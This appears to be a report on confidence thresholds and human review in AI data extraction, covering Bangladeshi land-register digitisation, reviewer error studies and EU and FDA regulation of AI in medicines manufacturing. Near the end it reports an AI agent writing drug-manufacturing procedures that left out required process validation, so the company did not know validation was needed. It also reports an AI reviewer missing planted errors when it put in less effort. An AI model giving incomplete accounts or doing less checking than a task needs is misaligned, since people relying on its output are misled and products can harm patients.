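A clerk can compare an approved field with the original document the same day, whereas a fraud may take weeks to discover. With regular audits like those proposed for the injury survey, the evidence could be a few days old instead of 15, so the same daily allowance would use up much less of the limit. Brom and Li tested a simpler routine, in which people labelled a random 5% of accepted items and the software retested the threshold every period. Where the change in the data made the model worse, this routine met the guarantee more often than the other methods they compared.

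## Digitising handwritten land registers in Bangladesh

A land-records project in Bangladesh has a person check every record and uses a confidence threshold only to decide how closely each one is checked. Other organisations can do the same if they can't guarantee their error rate on new documents.

The registers hold khatians, the official land ownership records, which list each holding's owners, their shares and its plot numbers. Clerks wrote them by hand in Bengali over several decades, and project staff have been typing them into databases page by page. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), of the company AI Geolab, describe a system to speed up this work. The pages contain personal data and may not leave government offices, so the software runs on one workstation with a 16 GB consumer graphics card.

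One wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record, and the mistake can be hard to undo. Alam (2025), in *Landowners trapped in digital 'maze' of errors*, describes a family with 0.19 acres under khatian number 550. After a government upload in 2023, the online record showed 3.59 acres and khatian numbers 551 and 1156. Land offices replied in writing that they had no authority to correct it. Nobody has established the cause, and nothing connects the case to AI Geolab's system.

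General-purpose models read these registers badly. Hasan, Ratul and colleagues (2026) tested six in *KhatianDoc*, none of them a current flagship, and the best scored 25.8% on extracting the rows of a record. One difficulty is that khatians express shares in a traditional system that divides the whole into 16 ana and has its own written symbols.

AI Geolab fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open 3-billion-parameter model that reads images, on about 130,000 pages that staff had already typed. One version reads index pages, which give a khatian number and a list of plot numbers. The other reads full records, which include the owners' details and shares. On 200 pages of each kind, from villages not in the training data, the models averaged 95.0% per field for index pages and 96.8% for full records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given two solved pages as examples, scored 78.7% and 81.2%.

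Index pages also have five location fields, such as the village and district, which clerks wrote inconsistently or left out. The office knows which register it is scanning, so the system takes the location from a catalogue. This makes 86.8% of index pages fully correct, compared with 7.6% if the model had to read the location fields too.

### Quick checks and full reviews

The model drafts each record, and the system sends the draft to either a quick check or a full review. In a quick check, the reviewer sees the values in large type next to the scan and either presses one key to accept them or opens the full editor. In a full review, the reviewer goes through the page field by field. Either way, a second person approves the record.

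A page gets a quick check if every field has a confidence score of at least 0.99 and no validation rule has raised a warning, for example about a duplicate plot number. A page wrongly sent to a quick check still has two chances of correction, which an auto-approved page doesn't have.

This changes the cost rule for the threshold. Suppose that quick checks miss a larger share of wrong pages than full reviews do. If p is the probability that a draft is correct, the quick check is the cheaper route when

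A quick check has a lower expected total cost than a full review when the extra errors it misses cost less than the reviewing it saves: (1 − p) × (share missed in quick check − share missed in full review) × error cost < full review cost − quick check cost, where p is the probability that the entry is correct.

At the earlier figures of $1 for a full review, $50 for an error and 14% of errors missed, a quick check that costs $0.30 and misses half the errors could replace full review above a confidence of about 0.961. This is lower than the 0.977 threshold for auto-approval at the same prices. If the quick check misses every error, its threshold rises to about 0.984, because the office pays for a check that catches nothing. The benefit of graded review therefore depends on how many errors people catch when they only have to press a key.

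### Why the lowest token works better than the first

The system scores each field by the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the value, and each page by its lowest field score. *Arctic-TILT. Business Document Understanding at Sub-Billion Scale* (2024) had already used the lowest token score for business documents, where it worked better than the geometric mean.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists later versions that do the same. Suppose a khatian number is 4827 and the third digit is smudged. The model might give the four digits probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.62 and 0.997. The page goes to full review because the lowest probability is 0.62, but it would pass if the score used only the first token's probability of 0.999.

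The table gives the AUROC of both scores.

| Value | Lowest token | First token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index page, khatian number | 0.961 | 0.599 |
| Index page, plot list | 0.956 | 0.641 |
| Index page, all fields | 0.946 | 0.525 |
| Full record, khatian number | 0.969 | 0.885 |
| Full record, share | 0.921 | 0.894 |
| Full record, owner details | 0.946 | 0.753 |

In the 200-page sample of index pages, the model got 12 khatian numbers wrong, 11 of them by misreading a single digit. The misread digit can fall anywhere in the number, so the first token is often no help in detecting the error. This is only a partial explanation, because the first token works much better for khatian numbers on full records than on index pages, and Munim and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

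*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026), by contrast, tested seven models on a varied set of documents and found that the first token's probability was consistently a better score than the average over all tokens. The findings may differ because the errors were of different kinds. When a model picks the wrong value from a page, like the footer date in OCBC's example, it makes that choice at the first token and then copies the rest. When it finds the right number but can't read one digit, the uncertain token can be anywhere in the number. An organisation should therefore look at its own errors before choosing how to combine token probabilities.

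### What the threshold lets through

At a threshold of 0.99, the system sent 2,702 of the roughly 5,100 index pages in the full test (52.8%) to a quick check. All but 19 of those (99.3%) were correct in every field. The next table shows the effect of other thresholds without the validation rules, which can only send more pages to full review.

| Threshold | Pages sent to quick check | Of those, fully correct | Share of all wrong pages sent to full review | Villages below 99% correct |
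| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 92.0% | 7 of 15 |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 7 of 15 |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 5 of 15 |
| 0.995 | 40.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 3 of 15 |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 of 15 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 would move about 1,030 more pages to a quick check. Roughly 35 of those pages (3.4%) are wrong. At 0.99, about 2,400 pages go to full review, and nearly three quarters of them are already correct.

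If each check costs $0.30 and catches half the errors, checking pages that are 99.3% correct pays for itself only if an error costs more than about $86. Recording a plot of land under the wrong owner could easily cost more than that.

These figures treat the earlier typists' transcriptions as correct, and nobody has measured their error rate. On the pages that passed, though, the model and the typists agreed 99.3% of the time, so the typists can't have made many mistakes there unless the model made the same ones.

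Only 0.6% of owner details reach the 0.99 confidence threshold and pass, and the model reproduces 31.3% exactly. An entry has about 150 characters of names and addresses, and one token below 0.99 is enough to fail it. If an entry had 100 tokens and each had an independent 95% chance of reaching 0.99, only 0.6% of entries would pass. The score still ranks owner details well, with an AUROC of 0.946, but a threshold suited to short numbers is too strict for long text. Staff therefore review nearly all owner details in full and check the names against national identity records. For the other fields of a full record, 51.1% of pages pass and 98.9% of those are correct.

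### Differences between villages

The share of passed index pages that were correct averaged 99.3% but varied by village. It was 100% in seven of the 15 test villages, between 99.2 and 99.8% in three, and between 96.0 and 98.9% in the other five. The share of pages that passed ranged from 16.7 to 87.6% across the villages.

Some of the difference between villages is due to chance. Three of the five villages below 99% had fewer than 60 pages that passed, so a single wrong page was enough to bring them below that level. If the true error rate were 0.7% everywhere, a village with 50 such pages would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one wrong page. A small sample can also make a village look more accurate than it is, since one with 50 correct pages out of 50 could still have an error rate of nearly 6%.

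Real differences in accuracy between groups are also common when confidence thresholds are used. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested thresholds on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In one dataset, when the model answered only half the items instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the next weakest. In another, the weakest group became less accurate as the threshold rose, because the model was most confident about that group when it was wrong. In the land registers, entries from a village whose clerk had unusual handwriting could be such a group.

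Pooling results can hide a weaker confidence score as well as a higher error rate. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026), one score ranked answers about equally well in English and Chinese when the results of five models were combined, but it ranked Chinese answers less well in four of the five models when each was assessed separately.

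AI Geolab's developers had picked a threshold of 0.99 after a first look at pages that included some from the test villages, which could have made the results look too good. They therefore also chose thresholds using 14 other villages and applied them to the 15 test villages. The lowest threshold with 99% accuracy on the 14 villages was 0.965. In the test villages, 70.2% of pages passed this threshold, but only 98.7% of those were correct, and accuracy was below 99% in seven villages. The shortfall is small, and the 95% confidence interval of 97.9 to 99.4% includes 99%. As with the receipts, a threshold that only just meets its target on one sample will often miss it on the next.

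Learn-then-Test, with an error limit of 1%, gave a stricter threshold of 0.989. This threshold passed 54.5% of test pages with 99.2% accuracy, though accuracy was below 99% in five villages. The method's guarantee assumes that pages are independent, but pages from one village share a register and often the same handwriting. The result also depended heavily on the villages in the sample. When Munim and colleagues set a threshold for each test village using the other 14 test villages, the same method passed only 10.9% of pages, and none in seven villages.

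No rule they tried both reached 99% in every village and passed a useful share of pages. They advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing its quick-checked pages.

An audit can detect frequent errors in a village's pages much more easily than it can confirm that the pages are accurate. The test villages had an average of 180 pages each that passed. At most one of those 180 can be wrong if 99% are to be correct, and an auditor would have to check 140 without finding an error to be 95% sure of that, so the office might as well review them all. Checking 50 pages, however, has more than a 90% chance of finding an error if 5% of the pages are wrong. A sensible routine would be to review the first 50 or so pages that pass in each village, and to keep the stricter threshold if any of them is wrong.

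All the data come from one district, and the same clerks may have written the registers of several villages, so even the test villages may have contained familiar handwriting. The drop could be larger in a new district, as Kentucky's cancer registry found with software from Seattle. This matters because of the scale of the work. Ekushey TV (2026), a Bangladeshi broadcaster, reports an agreement between the land ministry and the UN Development Programme to digitise about 85.2 million land records in 61 districts. There is no stated link to AI Geolab's system, but an error rate of even 0.1% across that programme would mean about 85,000 wrong records.

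### How much time the drafts save

In a timing study, four operators each processed the same 30 index pages and 30 full records. Each operator typed 15 of each kind from the scans and checked the model's drafts of the other 15. Two operators typed each page, and the other two checked its draft. A page counted as correct only if every field matched the earlier transcription.

| | Index pages | Full records |
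| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed compared with typing, all pages | 3.0 times | 2.9 times |
| Pages sent to quick check | 3.3 times | 4.7 times |
| Pages sent to full review | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Correct when typed | 56 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Correct when checked from a draft | 59 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The overall time saving is fairly convincing, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.6 to 3.5 times for index pages and 2.5 to 3.3 times for full records. But four operators are too few to represent a whole workforce. In *Transcribing Against Time* (2017), 12 people each had 20 minutes to correct speech transcripts, and the fastest made more than twice as many changes as the slowest.

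Drafts don't always save time. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) found that correcting automatic transcripts was worse than the fully manual process. Even perfect transcripts would have made the work only about 4% faster, because someone still had to read them through. Reading a few numbers beside a scan takes much less time than reading a speech.

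The study provides weaker evidence about accuracy. The difference between one wrong index page in 60 and four in 60 could easily be chance, and one in 60 is compatible with an error rate of almost 9%. For full records, the gap between 37 and 14 is too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect spelling. The model learned from earlier transcriptions, so its drafts probably follow the same conventions for names and addresses. An operator typing from the scan could choose another acceptable spelling, and the whole page would be counted as wrong.

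Full review seems to work. About 27% of the index pages sent to full review have an error in the draft, so the operators probably saw seven or eight wrong drafts on that route, and only one checked page in the whole index test was still wrong. There is almost no evidence on quick checks. Only 16 index pages took that route, and at an error rate of 0.7% there was about an 11% chance that any of them was wrong, so the operators may never have had a mistake to catch. Munim and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure whether reviewers start confirming drafts without looking, and at the data owner's request they publish no usage statistics from the live system.

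Most of the time saved on index pages comes from the AI draft rather than the confidence threshold. Even on the pages that got a full review, which were the harder ones, operators were 2.9 times faster than when typing. An office that didn't trust its quick checks could review every index page in full and probably still finish in little more than a third of the time that typing takes.

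## What human reviewers catch and miss

Nobody has measured how many errors the land-office reviewers in Bangladesh catch. In London, an error got into a patient's medical record even though the reviewer had spotted it.

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy man in his twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but an entry from around that time, labelled as the work of an AI tool called Annie, described chest pain and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed type 2 diabetes and doses of several drugs, all of it false, and gave the source as "Health Hospital" on Care Road in "Health City".

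Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, called this a one-off human error. He said the staff member checking the summary noticed the mistake and began correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. He also said that the software only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person has to review every document before filing it. Anima Health, the company behind Annie, didn't respond to Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

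If Noble's account is right, a test that counted the errors reviewers noticed would have rated this review a success. An organisation therefore has to compare the database entry after review with the original document. A simple rule that checked the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals would also have stopped this record.

A failed review can be worse than no review, because the record looks finished afterwards. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-aid payments in which a reviewer handled the cases flagged by AI and ordinary checks covered only the rest. In the simulation, 25 jurisdictions still met the target when the AI flagged fewer errors, and 24 did when reviewers corrected 60% of the flagged errors instead of 80%. The difference is small. It arises because ordinary checks can still find an error that the AI missed, while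 nobody rechecks a flagged case.

### Two tests of suggested codes

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tried twice to find out how a suggested code affects the person who sees it. Kaplan (2021), in *Note to Reviewer*, set out the first study, which the document's file name dates to April 2015. The plan was to have 1,260 online workers read 24 fictional injury reports each and pick the employee's job title from a list of ten. Sixty of them would get no suggestions. The other 1,200 would get three per case, with these conditions varying between groups:

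- The instructions described the software either as highly accurate or as still liable to make mistakes.
- The suggestions came with probabilities, in ranked order, or with neither.
- They appeared before the worker chose a title, or afterwards with a chance to change the answer.

In half the cases, the probabilities or ranks would contradict common sense, for example by putting "firefighter" last for someone who puts out fires. The Bureau planned to measure accuracy, time and confidence, but it doesn't seem to have published any results. The correct title appears to be among the three suggestions every time, so the study couldn't have shown what people do when all the suggestions are wrong, a situation SEER warns its cancer coders about.

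Oh (2019), in *Rapid Implementation of Test Design Using Python*, describes a second test, on real records from another of the Bureau's surveys. Over three weeks in 2019, eight staff reviewed almost 1,500 occupation codes. For each record, a program randomly set how much of a model's prediction the reviewer saw. Reviewers saw no prediction for some records and a note on whether the prediction matched the entered code for others. For the rest, they saw that note and the model's five most likely codes, with or without probabilities. The program timed each review, and reviewers reported whether they suspected an error.

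Because all eight reviewers worked under every condition, differences in their skill would largely cancel out. Other organisations could copy this design at little cost, ideally with verified answers for some records, which would reveal errors that no reviewer suspected. Oh was still analysing the results in September 2019, and none appear to have come out since.

### Which errors people notice

In a larger experiment with published results, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Beside each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models had made in earlier work.

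| Figure shown | Workers who judged it correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Had a wrong digit | 82% |
| Came from the wrong year or emissions category | 77% |
| Broke a rule about which figures count | 31% |
| Was correct, but only a specialist would know | 21% |

Most people missed those errors even though the rules were on every screen. The last row comes from a single table, and the workers weren't specialists.

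Beck and colleagues show the overall rates only in a chart, but their other results allow an estimate. They measured performance on seven of the tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. If the four errors were one misread digit, one wrong year, one wrong category and one broken rule, workers caught about two thirds of them. The workers' overall accuracy of about 67% then implies that they rejected about a third of the correct figures. Most of those rejections came from the table that needed a specialist, and workers probably rejected the correct figures in the other two about one time in ten.

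Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. As a result, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy barely changed. Reviewers have the same reason to accept values on a data-entry screen where accepting takes one key and correcting takes typing. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones.

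Workers who distrusted AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all wrong.

### Where checking a draft works well

AI drafts can still lead to better data than manual work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared fully manual extraction from published studies with a process in which a person verified data extracted by versions of Anthropic's Claude. The comparison took place within six ongoing medical evidence reviews. Of 9,341 values from 63 studies, 9.0% were wrong with Claude's help and 11.0% without it. Using Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

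The improvement in major errors was negligible (2.5% against 2.7%). The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since errors in the same study may cluster, as they did on the receipts. The 9.0% includes only errors that remained after checking, so it can't be used to work out how many of Claude's mistakes the reviewers caught.

When a model extracts the data, most of the remaining work is checking. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, extraction took 4.5 minutes per article with the model alone, 64.5 minutes with human verification and about 240 minutes by hand. An organisation that wants to save more time will be tempted to shorten the hour of checking.

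In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested 66 law students on debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. The students checked whether each file met seven legal requirements, such as evidence for the debtor's address or the date of the last payment. Half of them saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, each with quotations linked to their source pages. The assisted students were 25.9% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate.

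Students had the most trouble with the last-payment date. Without the assistant, they caught 29 of 32 defects but wrongly rejected about 42 of the 172 defect-free files. With it, they caught 31 defects and wrongly rejected about 23 files. The assistant helped mainly by showing them evidence they would otherwise have overlooked.

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was wrong about 7.3% of the time and the students using it about 6.3%. If the students corrected more than half of its mistakes, the ones they missed account for less than 3.7 points of their 6.3% error rate. The remaining points, at least 2.6, must come from correct recommendations that they overruled, or about 3% of all its correct ones. These new errors offset much of the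 benefit of the students' corrections, and on one requirement they were less accurate than the assistant alone.

### Why rare and plausible errors get through

In Beck and colleagues' test, either 40% or 70% of the figures each worker saw were wrong. In the Bangladeshi quick checks, about 0.7% of pages contain an error. A reviewer there has to read more than 140 pages on average to find one, and never learns about the errors they miss. Careful reading is hard to sustain because it almost always gives the same result as pressing the key immediately.

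How rarely the software errs also affects what a reviewer should conclude from disagreeing with it. Suppose a clerk misreads 2% of smudged numbers. If the software misreads 30% of them, it is wrong in about 95% of disagreements. If it misreads only 0.7%, it is wrong in about 26%, and the clerk would usually be right to defer to it. But a clerk who always defers will never correct anything, so disagreements need a closer look at the page or a third reader.

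*Counting the Bandages* (2026) studied how effort affects review, using an AI reviewer instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts of company results that contained at most one planted wrong figure, and it could look up the original statements one line at a time. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. Reduced effort accounted for all the additional misses. People may be different, since they can look straight at a digit and see the one they expect.

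Plausible errors are also difficult because a reviewer who only checks that the value is on the page will find the footer date in OCBC's broadcast confirmation and accept it. But the small gap between 82% and 77% in Beck and colleagues' results suggests that people can catch this kind of error when they're looking for it. The drop was much larger when spotting the error required knowledge of the rules.

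Reviewers may also be least reliable on the same entries as the machine. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* found that statistical models and human coders tend to make similar mistakes when coding survey answers. The law students and their assistant seem to have made different mistakes, perhaps because their task was mostly to find facts in long files, whereas an ambiguous survey answer is hard for both people and models to interpret.

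Omissions are probably the hardest errors to see, because there is no value on the screen to question. Missed items were the most common error in both of Gartlehner and colleagues' processes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI tools. The best tool caught 71, and the tools together caught 93. The seven that every tool missed were all passages that Litvak had deleted. Reviewers of forms should therefore also see a sample of the fields the software left blank.

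### How reviewers' mistakes move the threshold

The earlier cost rule used m, the share of errors that reviewers miss, but ignored correct values that they change. Let o be the share of correct values they make wrong. If a value has probability p of being correct, a review removes (1 − p) × (1 − m) errors on average and adds p × o. It is worth paying for when the difference, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review. Auto-approval is therefore cheaper when

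p > 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost + o) ÷ (1 − m + o).

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 records, with a review costing $1 and an error costing $50. The 7,000 approved records contain 70 errors, and the 3,000 in the queue contain 430. The miss rates of 18% for misread digits and 69% for broken rules come from Beck and colleagues' experiment, and the 3% rate comes from the estimate for the law students.

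| Errors missed | Correct values changed | Errors left in the database | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14% (earlier example) | 0% | 130 | 0.977 |
| 18% | 0% | 147 | 0.976 |
| 69% | 0% | 367 | 0.935 |
| 18% | 3% | 225 | 0.941 |
| 69% | 3% | 444 | 0.853 |

Even in the queue most values are correct, so changing 3% of the correct ones adds 77 errors, about as many as the reviewers miss at the 18% rate. In the last row, 3,000 reviews remove only 56 of the original 500 errors. Removing each one costs about $53, more than leaving it in.

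Because reviewers also change some correct values, the auto-approval threshold again has a ceiling, above which the extra reviews introduce more errors than they fix. If reviewers miss 18% of errors and change 3% of correct values, the ceiling is about 0.965. An organisation that sends everything to reviewers because the data are important may therefore be making the data worse.

Lowering the threshold is the right response only while reviews are this poor. When reviewers miss 69% of a certain kind of error, it is better to send those values to someone who knows the rules, or to have software check them against the rules.

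### Measuring and improving the review

Planted errors are the most direct way to measure m. The organisation takes records with known answers, changes some values to match the kinds of mistakes its own software tends to make, and mixes the records into the queue. If reviewers miss 18 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 11 to 27%. The organisation should leave some of the test records correct, to measure o as well. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) used this kind of mixture, giving students four sound and four flawed AI writing suggestions and requiring a separate decision on each. The software must restore the true values afterwards whatever the reviewer saves, or the test could cause an error like the one in London.

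Planting errors works best where errors are already common. One planted error per 200 records hardly changes a queue in which 14% of records are wrong, and at 3,000 records a day it takes about a week to plant 100. In a stream like the Bangladeshi quick checks, the same rate would raise the share of wrong pages from 0.7% to 1.2%, which might make reviewers more alert than usual. Planting 100 errors would also take 20,000 pages.

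Two people can also check the same batch without seeing each other's work. Suppose one finds 60 errors and the other 50, with 40 in common. The first person found 40 of the second's 50, which suggests that the first person catches 80% of errors and that the batch contains about 75, including about five that both missed. This estimate assumes that they miss errors independently. If the same errors are hard for both, the first person's true catch rate is lower.

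Blind double entry, in which two people type each value without seeing the software's answer, prevents them from anchoring on that answer. It costs too much for a whole queue but is practical for a sample or a few critical fields. Kaplan's plan offers a cheaper option, in which the person answers first and then sees the suggestion. Hiding the machine's value from everyone would lose the gains that Worledge and Gartlehner found, and operators in Bangladesh were at least as accurate with drafts as without. For most fields, a link to the exact place on the page is probably better.

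Workload needs a limit too, though the evidence on how much time reviewers need is mixed. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court average four minutes to check a case against more than a dozen requirements, while unaided students in the study took nearly six minutes to check seven. In a sample of 92 cases, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. The students also had a checklist, which may have helped as much as the extra time. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjusting for other factors. After adjustment, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

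An organisation can find its own limit by planting errors at different daily quotas and measuring how many its reviewers miss. Suppose the team with 3,000 records in its queue gets another 1,000, which include 50 of the 70 errors that the software would otherwise approve. If reviewers miss 18% of errors and change no correct values, the original queue leaves 147 errors in the database, including those 70. The longer queue leaves fewer only if the miss rate stays below about 26%.

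## What regulators require of thresholds and human review

In regulated industries, an organisation may have to justify its threshold to an inspector. The most specific official text on this is a draft annex to the European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines manufacturers. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission opened a consultation on it in July 2025.

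### Thresholds in the draft rules for medicines

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". Because this definition includes data integrity, the annex covers some data entry. Suppose a factory's software copies mixing temperatures from handwritten batch records into a database with nobody checking. An inspector could well call that critical, since the factory may rely on those temperatures when deciding whether to release the medicine.

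| Subject | Requirement in the draft | Equivalent in data entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence score | Log the score of each prediction during testing, where applicable | Data for a curve of coverage against selective risk |
| Threshold | Set an appropriate one, and consider marking very low scores "undecided" | A review queue |
| Acceptance criteria | Fix them before the test, at least as high as the performance of the process replaced | A measured error rate for the clerks |
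| Test data | Keep them apart from development, include every subgroup and verify the labels | A fresh gold standard covering each site and form |
| Operation | Monitor performance, and whether inputs still match the intended use | An audit sample and a check for drift |

The draft's clause on thresholds only requires a manufacturer to consider an "undecided" result, and only when the score is very low. A score of 0.90 for a temperature reading isn't very low, but if a review costs $1 and an error costs $50, the earlier cost rule would send the reading to a clerk. The draft doesn't require testing whether the scores are calibrated or whether they rank correct readings above wrong ones. Its examples of suitable metrics include F1, which can favour a checker that approves nearly everything.

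The clauses on test data are much stricter. Choosing a threshold is part of developing the system, so the manufacturer needs a second sample for testing and must record how often it uses that sample. Each subgroup must also be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. The draft gives no figure, but showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of readings are wrong takes 149 records without an error. Showing this separately for each of ten sites would take 1,490 records.

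The requirement to match the old process is hard to apply because the result depends on which readings count. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, the software got 5% of all records wrong but only 1% of those it approved, while clerks left 2% wrong. The software therefore passes only if the readings it left undecided are excluded. The fairest baseline is the clerks' error rate on the same records, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics measured for its injury codes. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to replace.

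### Human review in exchange for less testing

Under the draft, a manufacturer can test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the reviewer's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk, this may mean checking every output.

Reviewers who check every output can still miss a systematic error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client, a manufacturer whose software rated the seriousness of departures from procedure. The quality team approved each rating. When the manufacturer compared several months of ratings by site, it found that every incident at one site had been rated medium or low, although some should have been high.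 The software had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave low ratings when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing. No single rating had looked wrong, so a better reviewer might not have caught the problem. The draft's requirements to test subgroups and monitor inputs address this kind of failure.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, objected to the clause on checking every output. It proposed letting the risk of the process determine the level of review, and pointed to automated monitoring that alerts experts when a result crosses a predefined threshold (ISPE, 2025). This approach would save a lot of work, but the manufacturer would still need to audit a random sample of the outputs that raised no alert.

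### The bar on generative AI

The draft allows only static models in critical uses, which means models that don't learn while in operation. A model like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' autocoder, which staff retrain once a year, would count as static between retrainings, and the manufacturer would have to consider retesting it after each one. The model must also be deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and the draft says that they and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use them for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

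This restriction would exclude the language models that read receipts, invoices and land registers in the experiments described earlier, however high the threshold. It would also rule out the usual way of using agreement between repeated runs as a confidence score, which works only if the output can vary from run to run.

The prohibition drew strong opposition. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the annex. According to an EMA official cited by Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*, one of the main objections was to prohibiting a whole technology. Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on how the technology is used and the controls around it. ISPE argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude, and that the draft doesn't explain what makes an impact "direct". It recommended a graded risk scale like one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed.

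Drapeau gives technical reasons why the draft's controls are hard to apply to language models. The manufacturer can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that its test documents weren't in it. A vendor may change a hosted model without notice. And a high token probability doesn't mean that a statement is true.

These objections are weaker for reading forms than for writing reports. A factory's private batch records are unlikely to be in any model's training data. A model running on the organisation's own computer, like the one for land registers in Bangladesh, doesn't change unless the organisation changes it. The Bangladeshi model's token probabilities predicted its errors well, though Drapeau's doubts about confidence still apply when the documents change. A manufacturer could make a local model close to deterministic by always taking its most likely token, but the draft would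 still explicitly bar this type of model.

The EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA asked whether guardrails can reliably detect made-up data, how a system should escalate a case when guardrails detect uncertainty, and how much human oversight is still necessary with them in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but none appears to be public yet.

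In February the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting gave early 2027 instead, and the text was still a consultation draft in November. The requirement therefore doesn't bind anyone yet, and it may still change.

### An FDA warning letter about unreviewed AI output

The FDA has already cited a manufacturer for its use of AI, under rules that don't mention the technology. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter of 2 April to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and the master records that set out how to make each drug, and nobody had adequately reviewed these documents. Inspectors also found that it had distributed its products without first validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it hadn't known validation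 was legally required, because the AI agent never told it.

If the company resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The letter contains no exception for high-confidence outputs or for checking only a sample. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether the AI products were themselves medical devices.

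The letter does not settle whether manufacturers may auto-approve data entries. It is addressed to one company, which had also failed to test its drugs for microbes and had insects in its factory. The company used AI to write documents that govern every later batch, so there are few to review and an error in one can spread widely. Thousands of temperature readings are a different case, but a manufacturer couldn't cite the letter as support for approving them automatically.

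Someone who compared each AI-written procedure with the regulations might have found the errors in it, but wouldn't necessarily have noticed that validation was missing altogether. A reviewer needs to know the rules independently of the software to notice such an omission.

### When data extraction escapes the EU AI Act's strictest rules

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. Among the listed uses are deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, assessing a person's creditworthiness, and helping to examine asylum applications. Coding injuries or cancers purely for statistics doesn't seem to match any of them. The high-risk class also covers certain products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment.

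A system on the list can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. The condition most relevant to data entry is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, which the law firm Freshfields cites as the Act's own example. The other conditions cover improving work a person has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, and preparing for an assessment. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, says the Commission wants all four read narrowly.

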